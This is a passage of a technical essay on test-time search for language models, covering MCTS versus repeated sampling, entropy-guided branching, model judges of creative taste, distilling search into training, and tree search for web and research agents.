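Neither MCTS nor beam search differed significantly from best-of-8, though both generated considerably more tokens. The last row shows that the model often wrote a correct answer that the reward model failed to pick.

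Cinquin and colleagues also measured how well the scores predicted whether a solution would be correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. This helps explain why best-first search did very badly, since it relies heavily on scores of unfinished text and stops at the first complete answer. It also helps explain why their version of MCTS, which backs up only the scores of finished answers, had the best average rank of the tree searches. They tested only one pair of models, so a better process reward model could change the results.

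The selection rule can also cause problems. Ugadiarov and colleagues ran an AlphaZero-style search with a trained value model and Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 that they fine-tuned for each task. They compared the standard search with a version that uses sequential halving. The table shows averages over several settings at each search size.

| Search size | GSM8K, standard | GSM8K, halving | Game of 24, standard | Game of 24, halving |
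|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

With the standard rule, the largest search on GSM8K did worse than the smallest. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the trees behind wrong answers and found that the search had run most of its simulations on a few branches. The program then chose the most visited branch, so an early mistake could reinforce itself.

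Sequential halving prevents this by dividing each round's simulations equally among the remaining candidates. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, the program gives each candidate one simulation and drops the worst four. The remaining four get two each, and the last two get four each. In a separate test on GSM8K, restoring the standard rule at the first branch point lowered the score by 4.7 percentage points.

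Best-of-32 with the same value model scoring the answers solved 53.4% of the GSM8K problems, using about 3,500 tokens per problem. The large standard search used around five times as many tokens and did no better. On the Game of 24, best-of-32 solved 54.1%, roughly 30 points below a medium search that used a similar number of tokens. As in the tree-of-thoughts experiments, the search could drop a bad first equation early.

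### Fixed budgets and waiting times

Miyamoto and colleagues compared methods using the same budget of generated tokens per problem. Repeated sampling generated complete answers until the budget ran out. Every method then returned the answer that a process reward model rated highest. The table shows accuracy on the hardest level of a set of MATH problems.

| Model | Token budget | Repeated sampling | Standard MCTS | Budget-guided MCTS |
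|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 39.3% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30,000 | 45.0% | 43.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,000 | 63.2% | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30,000 | 70.2% | 65.9% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10,000 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30,000 | 76.6% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Across all the mathematics tests, which included AIME problems and runs with a 20,000-token budget, standard MCTS beat repeated sampling in five of 18 comparisons and lost in 11. It often opened new branches late in the search and then had too few tokens left to finish them.

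The budget-guided version keeps the exploration bonus proportional to the remaining budget and gives a growing bonus to unfinished texts deeper in the tree. It therefore explores widely at first and then concentrates on finishing its best candidates. It beat repeated sampling in 14 of 18 comparisons, tied in three and lost one, though many of the margins were small. Miyamoto and colleagues turned off the reasoning mode of Qwen3 32B because it would have used up much of the budget, so the results provide little evidence about models that already search within a single long answer.

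On physics problems, even standard MCTS averaged 23.7% with Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 14.7% for repeated sampling. But this comparison is a misleading guide to practical use, because the search relied on the correct answers, which wouldn't be available for new questions. Miyamoto and colleagues had no reward model for unfinished physics solutions, so they scored each one by completing it five times and checking the results against the correct answer.

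MCTS is also slow because each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones, whereas repeated sampling can generate all its answers at once. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, run several simulations at once and count unfinished ones as visits. In the earlier example, the first branch led by 0.76 to 0.73 after the second branch's bad result. When a simulation starts down the first branch, the extra visit brings both scores to 0.74. If unfinished simulations weren't counted, every simulation that started before the first one finished would follow the same branch.

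Their system also stops searches that look unlikely to succeed and gives the freed computing power to other searches. The score of a solution is the product of its step scores, each at most 1, so it can't rise as the solution gets longer. If every unfinished branch is already below the required score, more searching can't produce an acceptable answer. This rule applied to only about 5% of the problems in one test, so they relaxed it by ignoring branches whose first step had scored badly.

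In the worst case reported, these changes, combined with an existing method for stopping early on success, cut the time within which 99% of requests finished from 1,886 to 1,277 milliseconds. Requests handled per second rose by 15% to 76% in three of the four combinations of model and test. In the fourth, most problems needed only a few simulations, and running them in parallel cut the rate by about a fifth compared with early stopping alone. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on 500 MATH problems and by up to 7.5 points, or three problems, on a competition set of only 40.

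### When a tree beats repeated sampling

Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best when a program can reliably check the final result, as in mathematics with known answers or code with good tests. They report typical gains of 10–40% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline, since best-of-n also beats it by a wide margin on many of the same tasks.

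A reliable final check helps repeated sampling too. A tree adds an advantage only if complete correct answers are rare and the program can identify fairly early which partial answers are worth continuing. The Game of 24 meets both conditions. On easy problems, a few independent answers usually include a correct one. With an unreliable scorer, a tree can be worse than repeated sampling because it acts on the scorer's mistakes at every step. Wei and colleagues also advise against a large search when checking uses most of the computing budget.

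The reliability of the check also affects how a program should back up results through the tree. If four attempts from a branch score 0, 0, 0 and 1, their average is 0.25 and their maximum is 1. For code with thorough tests, Wei and colleagues recommend the maximum, since one working program is enough. With a noisy score, the average is safer because the maximum may be the largest scoring error.

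Comparing methods fairly is difficult because studies count different costs. Wei and colleagues suggest reporting the cost of writing, scoring and checking separately, and they estimate the total number of arithmetic operations as

2 × (writer's parameters) × (tokens written) + 2 × (scorer's parameters) × (tokens scored) + cost of exact checks

For a 7-billion-parameter model that generates 10,000 tokens, the first term is 1.4 × 10¹⁴. A scorer of the same size that processes those tokens once doubles the total. A scorer with 72 billion parameters raises the total to more than 11 times the first term.

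Guan and colleagues matched the number of complete solutions when they compared their tree search with the best-of-n setup from the base model's developers. That number doesn't show which method used more computation, because the best-of-n setup used a 72-billion-parameter reward model, about ten times the size of theirs, while the tree search generated many steps that never became part of a complete solution. Miyamoto and colleagues set an equal limit on generated tokens but did not count the computation used to read prompts or run the reward model, which can differ between a tree and a set of independent answers.

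Wei and colleagues find that search usually adds little to strong simpler methods for open-ended writing, where no program can check the result. MCTS could still back up a reward model's scores for finished stories, but more simulations would only give a better estimate of which continuations lead to stories the reward model scores highly.

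## What a human selector does, part by part, and what has been automated

A person steering a story in Loom ranks the continuations, chooses where to branch and how many samples to read, goes back to earlier text, edits it, notices surprises, and sometimes changes their mind about what they are writing. Programs can now do most of these jobs to some extent, and they do best on tasks whose results can be checked.

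| Part of the work | Nearest automatic counterpart | How close it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking continuations | Reward models, verifiers, model judges | Very close with an exact check; on open-ended text, sometimes as good as a second expert, but a weak guide to one person's taste |
| Choosing where to branch | Branching where the model is uncertain | Fairly close on problems with right answers; misses places where the model is confident but the writer isn't |
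| Choosing how many samples to draw | Rules based on scores, uncertainty or difficulty | Close, if the score is good |
| Going back | Backtracking, MCTS, redrawing a step after repeated failure | Close on checkable tasks |
| Editing and merging | Models that criticize and rewrite drafts | Close in skill, but something still has to decide what to change |
| Noticing the unexpected | Measures of improbability and difference | Partial |
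| Changing the aim | Novelty search, criteria that the program rewrites | Possible, but with no agreed way to tell a better aim from a worse one |

### Where to branch

Janus picks branch points by judging what is at stake in the text, while the adaptive branching that Reynolds and McDonell built follows the model's probabilities. Many systems from 2025 and 2026 also use the probabilities, but to solve problems without a person. They usually measure the uncertainty at each token by its entropy:

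H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

The sum is over every possible next token. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits, while a 99% to 1% split between two tokens gives 0.08 bits.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that only a minority of the tokens in a model's written reasoning have high entropy, and calls these "forking tokens". They typically connect one part of the reasoning to the next, while low-entropy tokens tend to finish a word or phrase.

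*Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a search method. The program branches at a token only if its entropy is in roughly the top fifth and the model also links it strongly to some earlier token. The second condition is meant to filter out words like "the", where high entropy may reflect only uncertainty about grammar. The program follows the few most likely tokens at each branch point and stops branching once the tree has 20 leaves.

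On 500 MATH problems, about 13 of these branches from a 7-billion-parameter model included a right answer as often as 20 independent samples did. With 20 of each, the branches included a right answer for 83.4% of the problems and the independent samples for 80.6%. Across 21 combinations of model and test, branching did better than independent sampling in 15, the same in four and worse in two. Branching at random places did much worse than branching where the model was uncertain.

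*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty to choose where to branch during training. The program first writes complete answers, then returns to the most uncertain tokens and writes new endings from those points. Because the new answers reuse old openings, 30 of them take about as many tokens as 16 independent ones. The program rewards each step according to the share of correct answers among those that continue from it.

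After this training, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 44.5% on six mathematics and programming tests, compared with 41.6% after ordinary training on independent answers. Two other models gained 2.1 and 1.3 percentage points. The tree version also trained on nearly twice as many answers per question and received rewards for individual steps, so the choice of branch points does not account for all of these gains.

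A model's uncertainty about a token is a rough guide to that token's importance. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most planning tokens, which set out the next stage of a solution, have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are planning tokens. Many of the others affect only the wording or the details of a calculation. The program in *TreeAdv* (2026) never branches at tokens on a list of the most obvious cases, such as spaces and brackets.

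High-entropy tokens also cluster together, so a program that simply picks the most uncertain ones can spend its whole budget on one short passage. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) requires at least 64 tokens between branch points, and *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (2025) makes another branch less likely after several in a row. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, average the entropy over each sentence and branch at the start of the most uncertain sentences. They compared five ways of choosing branch points with the same computing budget:

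| Where the program branches | At least one right answer |
|---|---|
| Random places | 10.0% |
| Most uncertain tokens | 12.0% |
| Evenly spaced places | 13.3% |
| Steps that get the most attention from the model | 14.7% |
| Most uncertain sentences | 17.3% |

Even spacing, which ignores the text, did slightly better than picking the most uncertain tokens. But the differences are small. All five figures are consistent with a total of 150 trials, and if that was the total, the best method succeeded only four more times than the second best.

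The choice mattered even less when Yu, Jang and Yu used the five methods to train a model. Training with branching at uncertain sentences gave the best single-answer accuracy on MATH problems, 63.5% compared with 61.1–62.1% for the other methods. With eight attempts per problem, the model trained this way solved 81.7%, and the one trained with random branching solved 81.6%.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *APPO*, examined whether uncertain tokens affect the outcome. They found that branches from higher-entropy tokens did not consistently vary more in whether they succeeded. Their program therefore scores each token by multiplying its entropy by a measure of how much recent training has raised the probability of the text that follows.

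The new method scored higher than *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025), which branches after the model uses a tool, such as a search engine, if the result has made the model less certain. Across ten tests, the new method averaged 62.2% versus 58.3% with one model, and 57.4% versus 55.3% with another. But the new method also changed how training credits each step, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

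Janus's idea of the stakes is closer to value than to entropy. A branch point matters if its options lead to results of very different quality, however likely each option is. A program could look for such points by comparing value estimates. *Branching Policy Optimization* rejects this method because it needs a separate value model, and early in training, differences between the estimates might only reflect that model's mistakes.

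An uncertainty rule also misses choices the model is confident about. Suppose the model gives a 98% probability to the lighthouse keeper going downstairs to meet the man from the harbor board. The entropy is only about 0.14 bits, so the program doesn't branch. But a writer may see that the rest of the story depends on this meeting and have the keeper lock the door instead. Entropy is therefore a useful shortcut in problem solving, where any route to a right answer will do, but a poor substitute for a writer's judgment about which choices matter to the story.

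### How many samples to draw, and when to go back

Janus keeps sampling until a continuation is good enough. A program can copy this rule exactly by drawing samples until one passes a set score, so the quality of the result depends on the score.

A program can also adjust the number of branches to the difficulty of the task. Yu, Jang and Yu begin with a few complete answers and calculate V, the share that are right. They then take the maximum number of branch points per answer and the maximum number of branches at each point, multiply each by 1 − V, and round up. Suppose the program starts with four answers and both maximums are four. If two of the answers are right, it adds two branches at two points in each answer, or 16 in all. If none is right, it adds 64, and if all four are right, it adds none.

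This saves computation on easy problems and may also improve training. When they trained models on easy problems only, more attempts per problem reduced the share of test problems that the models could solve at least once in 256 tries. They suggest that the models had overfitted to a few familiar types of solution.

*Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon) sets the amount of search by the model's own uncertainty, so it needs no answer key. This could waste effort on creative text, where the model may be uncertain because many continuations are equally good. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that in reasoning, too, uncertain tokens can lead a model into unnecessary checking and backtracking. Its training method gives those tokens less credit when they appear late in answers that are right but too long.

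Going back is already a standard part of depth-first search and MCTS, but deciding how far back to go is harder. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) addresses this for models that use tools to answer questions about images. Earlier methods kept the tool call and tried different continuations after it, which can't help if the model cropped the wrong part of the image. The new method goes back to just before the call and samples a different call, but only if every attempt that used a tool has failed.

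This is fairly close to what a person does after several bad continuations in a row, when they begin to suspect that the problem is in the paragraph above. But it depends on a reliable check for failure, and on the programmer knowing in advance that tool calls are a likely place for the mistake. A writer may also go back for other reasons, such as a later idea that makes an abandoned branch interesting again. MCTS can return to a neglected branch too, but only when its scores and visit counts favor it.

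### Editing and merging

In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell wrote that humans still had an advantage over language models at editing text and merging the interesting parts of two branches. This is out of date as a claim about ability, since current models can rewrite a paragraph or combine two drafts on request.

*LLM Review* (2026) automates a whole round of editing. Several models write stories, comment on one another's drafts and revise their own. They don't see each other's revisions, because sharing them would tend to make the stories more alike. GPT-4o then scores each story three times on five qualities, including character depth and speculative logic.

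The program therefore changes text as well as choosing it, so it can reach wordings that the first drafts didn't contain. But another language model judged the results, and it might share the reviewers' preferences. A writer who merges two branches also has a reason for wanting the parts they chose, while a program needs an instruction or a score to supply one.

### Do model judges have taste?

Taste matters most in ranking, because there is no exact check for which of two good paragraphs is better. Researchers often use a language model as the judge and measure how well it agrees with people. Several recent results favor the automatic judge.

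*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had five experts and a model judge compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge matched the majority of the experts on eight of the ten pairs. The uncertainty is large with so few pairs, and the reported range for the 68% figure is 54% to 80%.

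*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) found similar agreement on research proposals. Model judges made the same choice as human annotators about 72% of the time on originality and 77% on likely citation impact. These figures leave out ties, which may have been the hardest cases.

Model judges can also be better than cheap human ones. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two open models agreed with experts far more than crowd workers did on the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries. The crowd workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, which suggests that many of them weren't distinguishing between the criteria. Like the crowd workers, the models did badly on fluency, giving much lower scores than the experts did.

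There is also some evidence that language models can rate literary writing much as people do. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings closely matched the average of two human annotators on originality, fluency, flexibility and elaboration, while GPT-4o's matched less well.

The clearest negative result comes from *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), which tested whether a model could pick out the creative plots from a set of 300, half of which counted as creative. A plot passed if the model gave it at least 4 for both logic and originality. Only three of the 150 creative plots passed, and none of the others did. The model graded very harshly, but this is little evidence about whether it could rank the plots. A selector only needs to pick the best of five continuations, so a judge that scores everything too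 low may still be useful.

People disagree about creative work too, and how much they disagree depends on the question. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) describes 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity in stories. Human raters agree moderately on single tests but strongly on the total. A judge's overall ranking is therefore easier to check than its rating of a single quality such as originality.

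### Average taste and strong selection

Agreement with experts is a different standard from agreement with the person writing. Gwern objects that preference training learns what people like on average, so it can produce text that suits nobody in particular. Hiring raters with better taste doesn't solve this, because the model still learns an average of their preferences.

Suppose a third of readers love spare prose, a third ornate and a third comic, and everyone's second choice is a plain, competent draft. The plain draft then beats the spare, ornate and comic drafts in two comparisons out of three, so a reward model trained on all the comparisons scores it highest, by ln 2, or about 0.69. Best-of-n returns the plain draft to every reader, though each of them would prefer one of the others.

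Gwern also argues that the problem gets worse with strong selection, such as picking one sample in 10,000. Suppose one reader's ratings of drafts have a correlation of 0.7 with average ratings, and both follow a bell curve. Out of five drafts, the one with the highest average rating would be about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean for this reader, a modest loss compared with 1.2 for the reader's own favorite. With 10,000 drafts, the figures are about 2.7 and 3.9, and the reader would prefer about 35 of the rejected drafts to the winner.

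In this example, stronger selection still helps the reader, but less than it could. It would do harm only if the score were badly wrong about some rare drafts, as in the experiments on overoptimization. Gwern's argument is therefore strongest as a claim about what a shared score misses, and it does not show how often such a score makes the chosen text worse.

The obvious remedy is to train the score on one person's ratings. Midjourney does this for images, and Gwern's profile is based on more than 9,000 ratings. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Gwern estimates that such personalization can contribute as much as half a prompt, with no further effort once the ratings exist. But few people will rate 9,000 passages of prose. Adding a written description of someone's taste to a model judge's prompt would take much less effort, but the description can include only what the person can put into words.

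Even a score that reflected the user's taste would not include the reason for a particular choice. Gwern's example is an illustration of an eye in a jar, meant to suggest AI researchers making a brain in a vat. The image generator had no information about the page the illustration was for. Gwern thinks a model with access to the rest of the site could perhaps have inferred the idea, so this obstacle may shrink as people give models more context.

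### Fewer real choices in tuned models

Preference training affects the options as well as the ranking. Yang and colleagues measured a tenfold drop in branching factor at the start of some answers. In bits, this is a fall from about 3.6 to 0.26, so a selector has very little to decide when choosing the first token.

They also tested whether tuning removes the other possibilities from the model or just steers away from them. When they gave a base model a short opening in the style of a tuned one, such as "Sure", its branching factor also fell quickly. This suggests that the narrow paths already existed in the base model, and that tuning mainly makes the model enter them. Unexpected text in the middle of an answer could temporarily raise the branching factor again, so a person who types one odd phrase may get more variety than one who keeps pressing "retry".

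In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern describes the effects on creative work, such as models drifting into rhyme when the user has asked for an unrhymed poem. Gwern also says that tuning makes the temperature setting useless, which weakens best-of-n because the samples hardly differ. This is partly borne out by a simple calculation: if one token has a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 still leaves the first at about 0.99. Temperature has more effect when the probabilities are closer.

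Gwern offers two reasons why developers accept the loss of variety. Tuning greatly improves the first answer a user sees, and the loss shows up only when someone compares many answers. Models trained on text from ChatGPT can also pick up its habits without any preference training of their own.

Loss of variety hurts both human and automatic selectors, but not on every task. More consistent answers to a mathematics problem can help if the model is usually right. For a story, low variety mostly takes away the choice of direction, and a better judge can't restore it. Per-token measures of variety may also overstate the loss, since tuned models tend to write longer answers, which have more places to differ.

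### The cost of a judgment

The strongest practical argument for automatic judges is their price. Suppose a 1,500-word story has five possible continuations of 100 words each. A person who remembers the story and reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes to read them, which costs $1 at $30 an hour. A model judge has to process about 3,000 tokens for the story, the continuations and some instructions, and might write 200 tokens in reply. At an assumed $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, that costs 1.2 cents and takes a few seconds.

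The model is therefore about 80 times cheaper per choice. For 1,000 choices, the person takes 33 hours and costs $1,000. The model costs $12 and, if the choices are independent, may take less than a minute.

How much information a choice provides depends on whose preference counts. If an expert is equally likely to prefer either of two texts, learning their choice supplies one bit. In the figures from the research reports, the model judge agreed with an expert 68% of the time, which supplies about 0.10 bits about that expert's preference. A second expert agreed 58% of the time, which supplies about 0.02. The model judge was therefore a considerably better guide to an expert's opinion than a second expert was, but it still provided only about a tenth of the information in the expert's own choice. Prompting the same judge ten times won't recover the rest if it makes the same mistake each time.

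Gwern estimates in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* that an image carefully selected by a person contains about six times as much information as a typical blog illustration but takes perhaps 100 times as much work. Gwern adds that with a perfect image model, a person could reach the picture they want in fewer than 30 rounds of choosing among four images. A sensible division of labor would have an automated judge that uses little compute discard clearly bad samples and leave a person to choose among the good ones.

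### Noticing a surprise and changing the aim

Loom's origin shows why a person might keep a continuation that a fixed score would reject. A character interrupted a fight scene with the first mention of the "Loom of Time", and Janus chose to follow the digression. A program scoring the text as a fight scene would probably have discarded it.

The simplest way for a program to detect surprises is to look for improbable text, but this also picks out strings of random letters, which are more improbable than any good idea. Similarly, an agent rewarded for surprise alone could watch television static forever. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding surprise that decreases with learning. This would reward an agent for studying a new theory but not for watching static, which never becomes easier to predict. The distinction is sensible but hard to measure for a single paragraph.

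Another approach is to reward difference and quality together. During training, Yu, Jang and Yu gave a bonus to branches that differed in meaning from others at the same branch point, but only if they also improved the chance of a right answer. This raised single-answer accuracy on MATH problems from 62.1% to 63.5%. When every branch could earn the bonus, accuracy was 61.6%, so rewarding difference helped only when the branch also had to improve the chance of a right answer.

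A search with a fixed score can't change its aim, because nothing it finds in a branch alters the score. An automated system can change its score, though. rStar-Math, for example, replaced its scoring model after every round of training. This improved its estimate of the goal, but the goal was still to find right answers to the same mathematics problems.

Novelty search keeps whatever differs most from its earlier finds, so it doesn't need a specific goal. *The Alien Space of Science* applies a related idea to research by sampling directions that are coherent but that scientists would be unlikely to think of. A model judge ranked 30 completed reports, ten each from this system, Claude and Gemini, and three of the top five came from this system. The test was small, but it suggests that a program can look for unfamiliar ideas without producing nonsense. However, the system selects for the same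 two qualities throughout, coherence and unfamiliarity.

A program can also rewrite the criterion. After each round, it could prompt a language model to read the branches, describe the most promising possibility and write new instructions for the judge. In the lighthouse story, the model might read about the letter in the keeper's own handwriting and change the instructions from "a quiet story about losing a job" to "a ghost story". This is not technically difficult, so the claim that only a person can change the aim midway is too strong.

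It is hard to decide which changes of aim to accept. If the program judges them by a permanent instruction such as "make the story more surprising", it can change a lower-level aim but still has a fixed one above it. If nothing is fixed, the program may drift toward criteria that are easy to satisfy. People may also have stable tastes, and a writer who changes plans may only be discovering what they wanted all along, but the writer can tell by reading the new branch whether they prefer it, while the program has to predict their reaction or show them the text.

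This matters less for tasks whose goal is set before the search begins. Someone who wants a proof of a particular theorem can let the program change its approach freely, because the proof checker stays the same. A writer like Janus has no such fixed check, and no automatic selector can yet dependably replace asking the writer.

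## From search to autonomy: training on selected text and searching over actions

A program that picks the best of several paragraphs is far from an autonomous agent. Its choices don't change the language model, so the next request needs just as much searching, and the program only produces text. Distillation preserves the gains by training the model on the outputs the search selected. Developers can also have a program search over actions, such as clicks on a website or changes to a codebase, and use the results to decide what to try next.

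### The loop of search and training

A typical loop has four steps:

1. The program searches for answers to a set of training problems, for instance with MCTS.
2. It keeps the answers that score highest or pass a check.
3. It trains the model to make those answers more likely. Many systems also train a value model on the search results, so that the next search has better guidance.
4. It searches again with the improved model.

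AlphaZero learned board games this way, and rStar-Math ran a similar loop for four rounds on mathematics problems.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of single attempts. A program that draws 20 answers and can check them exactly will find a correct one 88% of the time. If training on those correct answers raises the single-attempt rate to 30%, the program needs only six answers to reach the same 88%, and it can use the other 14 on harder problems.

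Wei and colleagues point out that a reward used in search guides the work on one problem and leaves the model unchanged, while a reward used in training changes the model and so affects its work on other problems. Scoring mistakes are therefore more serious in training. If a scorer overrates a faulty argument, a search returns one bad answer, but training makes the model more likely to repeat that argument in later answers, including during later searches.

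### Reinforcement learning with and without a tree

The reinforcement learning behind most reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, uses groups of independent answers instead of a tree. In GRPO, a common version, training makes an answer more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below.

If all the answers in a group are wrong, they all have the same score and the model learns nothing from them. With groups of 16 answers and a 1% chance that each is correct, this happens 85% of the time. Tree search can help with such problems if it finds correct answers more often with the same amount of computation.

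A tree also lets training credit individual steps, as in TreeRL. Suppose a program tries four first steps and continues each in four ways, which makes 16 answers. Three of the four answers that begin with step A are right, and the other 12 are all wrong. The success rate is 75% after step A and 19% overall, so training can credit step A with the difference of 56 percentage points. Without the tree, every token in an answer gets the same credit, so the one wrong answer that began with step A would count against that step even though the step was good.

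*d-TreeRPO* (2025) tests how much step-by-step credit matters in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. It compares step-by-step credit with two versions that apply the final reward to every token, one using the same tree of 16 answers and the other using 16 independent answers. Both did consistently worse, especially on puzzles. All three versions used 16 answers, so the gain didn't come from having more of them.

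Some systems also learn from failed searches. *Reinforcement Learning*, a course page from DAIR.AI, describes DeepSearch, which runs MCTS during training. When a search finds no correct answer, DeepSearch uses as a negative example the wrong solution in which the model was most confident.

### Distilling MCTS with PPO

In *Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO* (2026), the blogger at2005 compared a model trained on MCTS results with one trained by reinforcement learning without tree search. The task was Countdown, which is like the Game of 24 except that the target changes.

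A Korean summary of the post, *PPO를 활용한 언어 모델의 Tree Search Distillation*, gives the details. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. It marked its reasoning steps with tags, and each step was one node in the tree. Several searches ran in the same tree at once, with a temporary penalty that steered them toward different branches. A small added network estimated the value of each partial solution and improved during training. The program then used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that keeps each update small, to train the model on the best solutions from the search.

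| Method | Average accuracy over 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| No further training | 3.1% |
| Best-of-n | 7.7% |
| CISPO, reinforcement learning without a tree | 8.4% |
| MCTS distilled with PPO | 11.3% |

The distilled model reached 11.3% without searching at all when it answered, so the improvement was in the model itself.

Training was unstable when the reward only marked answers as right or wrong. The program therefore used a reward that depends on the distance between the answer p and the target t:

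reward = 1 − 2 × min(|t − p|/t, 1)

If the target is 24, an answer of 24 earns 1, an answer of 23 earns 0.92 and an answer of 48 earns −1. This reward is a rough guide, because an expression that equals 23 may have little in common with one that equals 24. But it gives the model something to learn from when it has no correct answers. The test counted only exact answers.

The comparison has a serious weakness, which at2005 acknowledges: MCTS used more computation than GRPO to produce each training example. GRPO might have caught up if it had used the same computation to draw more answers. The task also favored tree search. After MCTS made little difference on GSM8K word problems, at2005 switched to a puzzle that suits a search through combinations. The result is therefore good evidence that a small model can learn what a tree search finds, but weak evidence that tree search is the best use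 of training computation.

In the post, at2005 also suggests that one reason DeepSeek failed with MCTS was that it used UCT rather than a selection rule that takes the model's own probabilities into account. Such a rule might have helped, but it wouldn't have fixed DeepSeek's inaccurate value model.

### When a branch is an action

A program can easily go back in a tree of text by continuing from an earlier prefix. In a tree of actions, each node is a state of something outside the model, such as a website with a half-completed form or a codebase after an edit. To try another branch, the program has to restore the state where that branch begins. Sometimes it can't, for example when it has ordered a sofa and can't cancel the order.

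After taking an action, the program can observe its actual effect. A language model's prediction of whether a button opens a list of filters or a new page may be uncertain, but clicking the button settles the question. Similarly, running code shows whether it crashes, and running an experiment produces a measurement. The program still has to evaluate whether the result brings it closer to the goal.

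### Tree search on websites

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, tested this on copies of popular websites. A typical task is to find the cheapest red Toyota under $2,000. Their program uses best-first search:

1. The model proposes a next action 20 times, and the program keeps the five most common proposals.
2. The program carries out each of the five and adds the resulting states to a list.
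3. It takes the most promising state from the list and has a model judge it 20 times from screenshots. A verdict of success counts as 1, being on the right track as 0.5 and failure as 0. If 12 verdicts are "on the right track" and eight are "failure", the state scores 0.3.
4. It repeats the process from there until a state scores high enough or it has examined 20 states, and then goes to the best state it has found.

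To return to an earlier state, the program resets the website and repeats every action that led there. The browser's back button isn't reliable enough, because it can lose typed text or the position on the page.

The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed when limited to five actions. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks, many of which involve images, and WebArena has 812.

| Test | Model | Without search | With search |
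|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 10.1% |

Without search, GPT-4o completed only 19.8% of VisualWebArena tasks when allowed up to 30 actions, so in 2024 letting an agent run longer was a poor substitute for tree search.

Koh and colleagues tested where the gain came from on a subset of 200 tasks. GPT-4o completed 24.5% of them without search and 37.0% with the full search. A search that looked only one action ahead reached 32.0%, so more than half of the gain came from trying the candidate actions and seeing what happened. Best-of-n over whole attempts, with the same model and scoring method, leveled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Tree search did better because it could abandon a bad attempt partway through.

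The success rate depended heavily on the quality of the scores. With one verdict per state instead of 20, it fell from 37.0% to 28.5%. When the program used the benchmark's own check for success, it rose to 43.5%. The agent still failed most tasks, probably because it often didn't propose the right actions or because five actions weren't enough. The check also doesn't measure partial progress, so it can't guide the search toward a solution that is still several actions away.

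Some other methods improved these agents more than search did. On WebArena, AgentOccam scored 43.1% without search, more than twice the 19.2% that GPT-4o scored with search. Koh and colleagues say that such systems gained from better ways of presenting web pages to the model, which could be combined with search.

Irreversible actions are the main obstacle to using this method on real websites. Koh and colleagues could reset their copies of the websites, but a program can't reset a real shop after each trial purchase. They suggest training a classifier to recognize and block such actions, or training a model to predict what an action would do so that the program can search in a simulation. Best-of-n is riskier here because it has to finish every attempt before comparing them.

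*WebOperator* (2025) found that a simple tree search can make an agent worse. With GPT-4o on a smaller version of WebArena, an agent that considered several actions at each step but never went back completed 54.84% of tasks. Adding a basic tree search lowered this to 51.61%. Careful handling of irreversible actions and a better rule for choosing actions raised it to 58.71%, and the full system reached 60.00%. These percentages fit a set of 155 tasks, which would mean that the basic search completed five fewer tasks than the agent without a tree, and the full system eight more. Such small differences could be partly due to chance, but they suggest that tree search helped only when the agent could go back reliably.

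### Tree search in research agents

Machine learning research is a better setting for tree search than online shopping. A program can save each version of its code and return to it later, and an experiment on a test dataset gives a score. But experiments can take hours on expensive hardware, so the program can explore far fewer nodes than in a search over text.

AIDE (2025) became the template for many later systems. *MLE-World* (2026) describes how it works. Each node is a complete program for a task such as classifying images. AIDE writes a few initial programs, tries to repair those that crash, and otherwise makes one change at a time to the best working program. It scores each program on data held back from training and submits the one with the highest score. Because each node requires one run, *MLE-World* trains a separate model to predict how experiments will turn out.

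AI Scientist-v2, also from 2025, uses best-first tree search across four stages of a research project, and the language model keeps a journal of what it has tried. Its predecessor developed each idea without using the results of the others.

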